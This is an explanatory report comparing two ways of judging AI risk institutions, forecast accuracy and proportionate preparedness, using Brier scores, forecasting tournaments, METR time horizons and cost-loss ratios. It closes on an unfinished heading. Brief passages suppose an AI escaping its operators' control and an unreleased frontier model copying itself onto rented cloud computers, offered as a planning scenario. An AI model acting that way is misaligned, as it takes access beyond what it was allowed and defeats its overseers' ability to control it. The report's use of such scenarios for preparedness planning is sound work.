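# Judging AI risk institutions by their preparedness or by the accuracy of their predictions

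## Two ways to judge an institution that manages AI risk

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the governments of the countries where people use them mainly manage the risks of AI. These risks include AI that helps an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and AI that escapes its operators' control. Specialists disagree about how likely each harm is, how large it would be and, most of all, when it could come. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Both dates appear in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay on how to plan despite this disagreement.

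We can judge an institution that manages AI risk by whether it foresaw what happened, or by whether the preparations it kept in place suited what it could reasonably have expected. An institution can pass one test and fail the other. The choice between them matters because evidence about AI risk comes slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

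A forecast is a stated probability that a specific event will happen by a given date. Forecast accuracy is how closely such probabilities matched what then happened, over many questions. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of ability, and giving it as a single year hides the uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of early dates, gave 2030 as his median year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. As Forethought points out, almost anyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean three to five.

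A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. An institution's preparedness posture is everything it keeps ready before it knows whether or when it will need it, including plans, legal powers, trained staff, safeguards and stockpiles. That posture is proportionate if its cost and strength match the likelihood and size of the harm, given what people could know at the time. An institution can fail this test by doing too much or too little.

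### Two agencies, and then four

Suppose two government agencies must each estimate the chance that, within two years, a publicly available AI model will let an amateur disable the control systems of a regional power grid. Agency A estimates 10% and Agency B estimates 60%. Only Agency A has a response plan, which names the official in charge and the legal powers she would use. The agency has rehearsed the plan twice with grid operators and AI companies.

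Eighteen months later such a model appears. This one event cannot establish that B forecast well and A badly, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A judge needs the rest of each agency's record. If about 60% of the developments to which B gave a 60% chance happened, and about half of those to which A gave a 10% chance did too, it is fair to call B the better forecaster. Two more agencies complete the possible combinations. C forecasts as well as B and has a plan like A's, while D forecasts as poorly as A and has no plan.

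| | Tested, proportionate plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecasting record | Agency C passes on both standards | Agency B passes on forecast accuracy and fails on preparedness |
| Poor forecasting record | Agency A fails on forecast accuracy and passes on preparedness | Agency D fails on both standards |

C and D are easy to judge, so the dispute is over A and B. B estimated that it faced six times the expected harm that A estimated for itself, so B's good forecast makes its neglect harder to excuse.

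Suppose instead that the two years pass without an incident. A has paid for rehearsals it did not use, and a newspaper might praise B for saving money. But both agencies behaved just as they did in the first case, so a judge who reverses the verdict on their preparations because of the outcome shows outcome bias.

Both disputed cells have rough counterparts in real life. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the government had the general kind of threat right. But its preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which made the response to COVID-19 ineffective, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The journalist Kelsey Piper came closer to Agency A. On 6 February 2020 she wrote that the new coronavirus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic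 but still might. She then published an article urging readers to buy essential food and supplies. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020) counts her prediction as wrong and her advice as exactly right.

### The case for judging forecasts

If an agency forecasts a 60% chance that an event will happen by a certain date, anyone can check on that date whether it did. A scoring rule can then combine the results of many forecasts into a measure of accuracy that is hard to dispute. Preparedness is easier to fake, because an agency can write many plans without rehearsing any of them, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the plans would work until an emergency comes.

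There is also good evidence that forecasting skill exists and that tournaments can measure it. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, describe a four-year contest, sponsored by the US intelligence community, with more than 400 geopolitical questions. The winning programme found talented amateurs, trained them and pooled their estimates. Its error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market that included analysts with access to classified information. A scored record might also give leaders a reason to listen to forecasters. Tetlock and his co-authors ask whether a prudent American president would have been more likely to act on warnings of a pandemic in late 2019 if they had come from briefers with measured track records.

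However, the tournament questions resolved soon, and the organisers chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely. The worst AI harms may be rarer than that, and an institution may face one only once. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk, the risk of rare and extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues had already partly agreed. They saw sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to lose power as events become rarer, and acknowledged that nobody had tested the methods on such events. An agency could therefore score very well on a hundred questions about next year's AI models and still be poor at predicting the rare event it exists to handle.

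### The case for judging preparation

A correct forecast does not prevent harm by itself. In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht argues that knowing a little more about what is coming helps AI policy only if somebody turns that knowledge into policy, and he thinks too few people work on that step.

The best-known illustration of the argument is the early weeks of COVID-19. On 20 February 2020, Tetlock's "superforecasters", the top performers from his tournaments, gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. The stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Alexander infers that the pandemic was hard to predict, and that journalists and experts failed instead in deciding how to respond to the risk. He argues that even a 10% chance of a catastrophe on that scale justified tough measures, but many people treated "probably not" as though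 it meant "no". Liptay, interviewed by UnHerd, likewise said that governments did not have to foresee the pandemic but should have acted anyway.

Defence planners reached a similar position earlier. In 2011 US law required the Department of Defense to produce a 20-year forecast of the security environment every four years. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) argues that such long-range predictions are consistently wrong. The US designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they were vulnerable to roadside bombs and the Abrams tank burned more fuel than local infrastructure could supply. Danzig advises planners to "prepare to be unprepared" by buying adaptable equipment and shortening the time between a decision and its result.

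Mengesha and colleagues apply this thinking to AI. They ask a government to imagine that an unreleased frontier model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Without agreeing on how likely this is, officials can work out today who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let them shut the computers down. Papers on related subjects reach similar conclusions. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that sound governance cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper on AI and jobs, calls for "a shift from prediction to preparedness". *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, adds that effective protections against many AI risks take time to develop, so a government that waits for a threat to appear will have none to deploy.

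Judging institutions by their preparedness has its own weakness, which Alexander's account of the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci illustrates. In 2014 she warned about Ebola and cited an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander does not blame her for this, partly because warnings like hers may have helped contain the outbreak and partly because she claimed only that the epidemic might become that bad. This defence is reasonable in her case, but someone who only ever claims that a disaster might happen can never be proved wrong. A judge who ignores accuracy altogether therefore needs some other way to tell prudent warnings from needless ones.

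### Why preparation still rests on a forecast

Tetlock and colleagues agree that societies should do far more contingency planning, but they note that serious planning "becomes very expensive very fast". Planners must therefore set priorities, which depend partly on how probable they think each threat is, even if they never write down a number. Tetlock and colleagues argue that without some way to discard implausible threats, anybody with a frightening enough story could veto any technology.

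Even a method built to avoid prediction relies on it to some degree. Mengesha and colleagues choose their scenarios for variety instead of likelihood, but they begin with four classes of threat that other researchers already consider especially worrying: concentration of power, loss of control, and the use of AI in biological attacks and in cyberattacks. That choice is a rough judgment about what is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a government could reintroduce predictions by giving some scenarios more weight than others.

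Agency A shows how a bad forecast can undermine good preparation. Its response plan cost little compared with the harm, so a 10% chance was enough to justify it. But a backup control system for the grid might cost so much that it is justified only if the chance exceeds 40%. Agency A would leave it out, and on B's more accurate figure that would be a serious omission. A could not defend the omission by saying it had acted in proportion to its own estimate if it had reached that estimate carelessly, because the preparedness standard is based on what an institution could reasonably have expected.

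Better forecasts let an institution catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms, but they do not settle how cautious it should be. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves based on tournament results. An agency that wants to catch 84% of real threats would also flag 67% of harmless cases if it relied on ordinary forecasters, and 50% with superforecasters. Under their division of labour, forecasters try to improve those figures and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept.

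How accurate a forecast must be depends on the decision it informs. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most revisions to the expected date make no difference to anyone with a strong policy to pursue. That is true of a policy that makes sense on nearly any date, but less true of the costly backup system. A rough forecast is enough to fault the mayor in an example from Forethought, who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

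Most people who have thought about the matter combine the two. Danzig wants planners to make predictions and also to plan for those predictions to fail. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) define preparedness as efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" fast-moving AI emergencies. They would have the same government unit forecast dangerous capabilities and raise the alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends treating the recent shift towards earlier timelines as a real signal, while investing in abilities that would help in many futures.

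The EU already asks companies for both predictions and preparation. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of its voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a company commits to estimating when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. In the same document as the estimate, the company must describe the safeguards that each tier would require, which should be proportionate to the risk.

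### Who judges whom

This report considers four kinds of institution. AI companies build the models and decide when to release them. Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, supervise the companies under a law. AI security institutes are government bodies that test models and study their dangers, often without legal powers. Britain's, founded in 2023, depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. Emergency agencies take over when something has gone wrong, and most also deal with many other hazards.

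Voters judge governments at elections, usually on results, and few of them will have seen either a forecast or a plan. Legislatures can judge a government's preparations before anything goes wrong, as two committees of the British Parliament did in the same week of November 2026. In the Commons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's defences against AI risk, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a model's deployment. In the Lords, the National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) covered hazards of every kind and found the country "seriously underprepared". Both committees based these findings on powers, plans and safeguards, not on the accuracy of the government's past predictions.

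Legislatures also appoint commissions, often after a disaster, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for one on AI now and describes Congress as unprepared. In negligence cases, courts decide whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable and whether the defendant took reasonable care. This test is close to the preparedness standard, though it also requires modest foresight from the defendant. Auditors examine records and safeguards from within, and Wasil and colleagues propose stationing them permanently in AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Independent graders, mostly non-profit groups, score companies on what the companies publish or choose to disclose, and have no power beyond publicity.

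Anyone judging an institution by its preparations also needs some view of the future to tell whether those preparations are proportionate. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the office's work. They asked for a foresight unit. In 2026 a European Commission taskforce discussed pooling AI companies' own estimates of future capabilities into a single industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The office could then compare any one company's forecast with the pooled estimate, though all of the numbers would still come from the companies it supervises.

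## How AI forecasts are scored and what the scores show

A regulator that pools forecasts from several companies also needs a way to work out, some time later, whose forecasts were best. For yes-or-no questions the usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take the gap between the outcome and the stated probability, square it, and average the squares over all the questions:

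Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²]

Here n is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

Take two imaginary forecasters, Ruth and Omar, who each answer five questions about the coming year.

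| Will this happen within a year? | Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Ruth's penalty | Omar's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model scores 90% on a hard coding test | Yes | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| An AI company recalls a model after release | No | 40% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Thieves steal an unreleased model | Yes | 40% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A government bans a model | No | 40% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
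| An AI-run attack causes a power cut | No | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.24** | **0.142** |

Ruth was perfectly calibrated, since she gave every event a 40% chance and two of the five happened. But her forecasts don't help anyone choose which of the five to prepare for. Omar was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, an ability researchers call discrimination or resolution. On average he gave 75% to the events that happened and 33% to those that did not. More than two-thirds of his penalty comes from one bad miss, the recall.

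A forecaster can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Someone who gave 30% to both events that happened and 20% to the other three would have ranked them perfectly but scored 0.22, hardly better than Ruth. A client who noticed that the forecasts tended to be too low could correct for this by raising them, but no correction would make Ruth's forecasts more informative.

Five questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. If Omar is well calibrated and gives a 20% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about 20 of them should happen, but luck alone could easily make it 13 or 27.

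The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but states p. She expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes. An official who exaggerates a risk to get attention, or plays it down to avoid blame, should therefore expect a worse score.

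### The 2022 tournament

The longest forecasting record on AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

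Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Brier penalties for those two forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84. The institute also checked forecasts of AI scores on three standard tests, covering competition mathematics, exam questions across many subjects, and the comprehension of long texts. Across the Olympiad result and the three test results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

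A single miss at 2.3% could be bad luck, but four misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way. They are still not four independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

Experts forecasting in their own fields were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times the true figure. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly.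 Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend. An agency that cites a good Brier score should therefore have to show what a simple formula would have scored on the same questions.

The organisers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose views on human extinction deserved more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of any one person's score and could hide a weak relationship. Even so, a government cannot use these results to choose between the two groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither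 group's views much.

### Surveys of researchers and enthusiasts

Before these tournaments, the best-known forecasts came from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. In the 2022 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, that date was 2047, but the date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation was 2116. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that the wording mattered a great deal, which is one argument for treating timelines as broad ranges.

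Questions about the next twelve months are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the forecasts of 421 people who took a survey by the website AI Digest. The respondents were self-selected and fairly junior, and half expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its own models.

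| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating from low to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
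| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating from low to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high | 30% chance | Yes |

Most of the forecasts of test scores were close, except the one for hacking. The forecasts of danger ratings were worse. The median answers to the three rating questions had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but they are the ones in the table closest to what a risk manager needs to know.

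People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's test scores and still differ by decades on when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about how much the tests mean.

### Forecasting METR's time horizons

Many forecasters now use a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

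chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic marking.

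In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled slightly less than twice a year, which is less than fourfold annual growth. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

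In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her median. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks, but her original range has held up better than she feared.

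Forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) were similarly surprised. The panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years to map what they believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). On 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

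LEAP also asks about things that are much harder to check. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, with a middle estimate of 2050 if that happens. Asking what a panel will agree on gives a vague question a definite answer, but readers can easily mistake it for a question about whether the technology will exist. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because of an error involving a question framed this way.

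In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts of the growth rate are therefore safer to score than forecasts of the number of hours. But even the growth rate is hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

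A more serious objection is that success on METR's tasks may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, someone could forecast every METR result correctly and still badly misjudge how soon AI will automate research.

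### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* is a detailed story, published in April 2025 by a group that includes Kokotajlo, in which AI progresses to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story does not assign a probability to each event, so it cannot be given a Brier score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead estimated how fast events were unfolding compared with the pace they had predicted. They concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of that pace, and a preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

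Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing predictions definite enough to check. But they graded their own predictions, and the result depended on how they averaged them. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they rejected that method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Their reason was sensible, though an outside grader might have chosen differently. They also reported that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown on the mistaken graph, but at 104% of the pace of a central path from their April 2025 forecasting model that matched the scenario's speed.

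By November a different indicator suggested the opposite. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Their forecast depends heavily on METR's rough estimate and could change again when METR revises that estimate.

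### Why a good record says little about rare disasters

All of these results concern things that happen often or that researchers can measure every few months. Suppose instead that one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance if the first is right and a 95% chance if the second is right. It therefore favours the first forecaster by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. If the yearly risk is constant, and what happens in one year does not affect the next, the evidence after n quiet years is (0.99/0.95)ⁿ to 1. Ten quiet years give only 1.5 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of strong evidence, takes

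n = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 73 years.

A catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by only 5 to 1, short of the required 20 to 1, and would come too late to be useful. Even 73 years is too optimistic, because AI changes so quickly that the risk in one decade may have little to do with the risk in the next.

The Brier score is a poor guide to disputes over the size of a small risk. If the true risk is 5% a year, a forecaster who says 1% will on average score worse than one who says 5% by (0.01 − 0.05)², or 0.0016 a year. Omar lost 300 times as much on the model recall alone. An agency could therefore understate the chance of a catastrophe fivefold with almost no effect on its published record.

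One partial remedy is to score forecasts of smaller, more common events that might come before a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of LEAP that asked about a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, and also about smaller AI accidents and attacks, cybercrime losses, and when a major government would restrict a model's release. The questions about smaller events should be answered sooner. No one knows whether skill at forecasting them carries over to the catastrophe, and the zero correlations in the 2022 tournament are not encouraging.

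### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI may change the outcome it predicts, because companies and governments may act on it. Suppose an agency gives a 70% chance of an AI-run attack on hospitals within a year, the hospitals repair their systems in response, and no attack comes. The agency receives a Brier penalty of 0.49, while a rival that said 10% receives one of 0.01, even though the agency's warning may have prevented the attack.

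The agency could protect itself by making two conditional forecasts, perhaps 70% if the hospitals do nothing and 5% if they make repairs. If they all made repairs, a judge could score only the 5% forecast, and the 70% forecast that justified the repairs would go untested. If some hospitals ignored the warning, a judge could compare them with the hospitals that made repairs, but no such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that affects the whole world at once.

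The forecast that Lifland and colleagues made in November assumes no deliberate slowdown, but in the same post they urge companies and governments to slow down. If that happens, no one will be able to test the 2027 date fairly. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. For instance, a company that hears its rivals will have a powerful system by 2027 may spend more to get there first.

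Some companies can affect the score more directly because they control how a question is resolved. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, so nobody could score the AI Digest forecasters' 40% chance of a higher persuasion rating. A government that judges a company by its forecasts should avoid any question that the company can settle or void by itself.

### What scoring is good for

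Scoring forecasts still helps reveal both alarmism and complacency. If a commentator gives a 60% chance to each of a dozen specific events, her readers will eventually know whether she exaggerates. In 2022, a superforecaster who thought an AI olympiad gold medal was far off could have sounded sensible. The superforecasters' 2.3% estimate is on record, and it is a reason to treat their other low estimates about AI with more caution. The *AI 2027* group had also put its predictions on record, so it had to report in February 2026 that the world was behind its schedule.

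Short-range indicators also give an institution time to change its plans. An agency that had based its 2026 preparations on LEAP's forecast of 3.4 hours would have learned by 8 May that models had almost reached that figure, leaving it more than seven months to bring forward a safeguard planned for later. An agency that made no forecast would have seen the same measurement but had no figure of its own to compare it with.

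Scores can also correct an institution's view of which harms to prepare for. Suppose a health ministry had used the AI Digest survey at the beginning of 2025 to set its priorities. The median forecaster thought OpenAI was twice as likely to raise its cybersecurity rating as its rating for biological and similar weapons, so the ministry would have put biology last. OpenAI raised both ratings within the year. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give real help to people with little training, and Epoch AI reports that a separate study found superforecasters and biology experts had made much the same mistake. A ministry that scored its forecasts would know to distrust its next low estimate of that risk.

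## From a probability to a proportionate level of preparation

A ministry that distrusts its own low estimate must still decide what to buy. Meteorologists have used a simple rule for such decisions since the early twentieth century, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets it out. A person can protect herself against an event at a cost C. If she does not protect herself and the event happens, she loses L. Let p be the probability of the event:

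expected cost of protecting = C

expected cost of not protecting = p × L

Protection is the cheaper choice when C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L.

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the cost of a protective measure divided by the loss it would prevent. It is the lowest probability at which protection is worth buying. The ratios Richardson collected from real businesses are low, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A fruit grower with a ratio of 0.03 should therefore act on a 4% chance of damage, even though no damage will occur in 24 cases out of 25.

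### When two forecasts lead to the same decision

Suppose an AI incident would cost society $100 million, and one of a government's two advisers puts its probability at 5% and the other at 30%. Without protection, the expected cost is $5 million on the first forecast and $30 million on the second.

| Cost of full protection | Cost-loss ratio | Decision at 5% | Decision at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2% | Protect | Protect |
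| $10 million | 10% | Do not protect | Protect |
| $40 million | 40% | Do not protect | Do not protect |

If protection costs $2 million, the government can buy it without finding out which adviser is right. At $10 million, the decision depends on which adviser is right. At $40 million, the protection isn't worth buying whichever adviser is right.

Few safeguards prevent the whole loss. Richardson's more general version of the rule divides a measure's cost by only the part of the loss that the measure can prevent. If the $2 million measure would stop a fifth of the damage, its ratio is 2/20, or 10%, and the advisers' disagreement matters after all. To reach a proportionate level of preparation, an institution with many possible measures can apply the rule to each in turn, counting only the extra loss it would prevent once the cheaper ones are in place, and adopt those that pass.

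The rule minimises average costs over many occasions, which suits a fruit grower better than a government facing a disaster that may happen once. Richardson notes that most people are probably risk-averse and would pay for protection at a lower probability than C/L. For catastrophes, C/L is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the probability needed to justify action.

### What a forecast is worth

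The American meteorologist Allan Murphy argued that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's accuracy, which he called quality, from its value, meaning the benefit to people who use it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a scale for that value. A forecast scores 0 if it saves a user no more than knowing how often the event usually happens, and 1 if it saves as much as a perfect forecast would:

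value = (expense using the usual frequency − expense using the forecast) / (expense using the usual frequency − expense using a perfect forecast)

Suppose a damaging attack on a country's hospital networks occurs in 10% of months. One forecaster says 10% every month. A second, who is perfectly calibrated, says 30% in one month out of five and 5% in the others. Her Brier score is 0.08, compared with 0.09 for the first forecaster, so she is more accurate. The table gives the average monthly expense, in millions of dollars, for three hospital groups that would each lose $100 million in an attack but pay different amounts for a month's protection.

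| Cost of protection | Using the usual 10% | Using the second forecaster | Using a perfect forecast | Value of the second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The first group protects itself every month whatever she says, and the third never protects itself, so neither benefits from her extra accuracy. The second group pays $10 million in one month out of five, which averages $2 million a month. In the other months it accepts a 5% chance of losing $100 million, which adds an average of $4 million a month.

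Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined a single best-guess forecast of rain five days ahead. The forecast gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight, but gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6.

Improving a forecast on one measure of accuracy can even make it less valuable. Doswell and Brooks point out in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that a forecasting service can catch more storms by predicting storms more often, which hurts anyone for whom false alarms are expensive. They also describe a farmer who gets less than an hour's warning of hail and can do little to save the crop. She can buy hail insurance, but that decision depends on how often hail falls in her area, so better warnings would hardly affect it.

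This way of measuring value also shows a weakness in the Brier score. Murphy showed in 1966 that a forecaster's proportional improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the usual frequency equals the average value of her forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real ratios seem to cluster near 0. For heavy rain that fell on 2% of occasions, Richardson found an improvement of only 0.06, yet the same forecasts gave some users with low ratios about 0.6 of the value of perfect foresight. An agency with cheap safeguards against a rare AI disaster is in a similar position to those users, so it should not dismiss a forecaster because of an unimpressive overall score.

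### Comparing what was done with what the rule required

To judge an institution's preparations, a reviewer can reconstruct the decision as it looked at the time. She first works out what probabilities a careful person could have reached from the evidence then available. She then estimates how much each possible measure would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, and compares the measures that satisfied the rule with those the institution took.

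The two agencies discussed earlier estimated the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid at 10% and 60%. Suppose the attack would cost $10 billion and the reviewer concludes that any estimate between those two was reasonable. The table covers each measure separately.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Cost-loss ratio | Was it reasonable to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed response plan | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% | No |
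| Backup control system | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% | Depends on the estimate |
| Rebuilding the grid to run without computer networks | $7.2 billion | $9 billion | 80% | Yes |

The reviewer can criticise an agency for having no response plan, or for wasting money on rebuilding the grid, without deciding which forecast was better. She needs to examine how an agency reached its estimate only when judging the backup system, and only for Agency A, because Agency B's estimate of 60% was enough to justify the system.

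### The sinking of the *Anna C*
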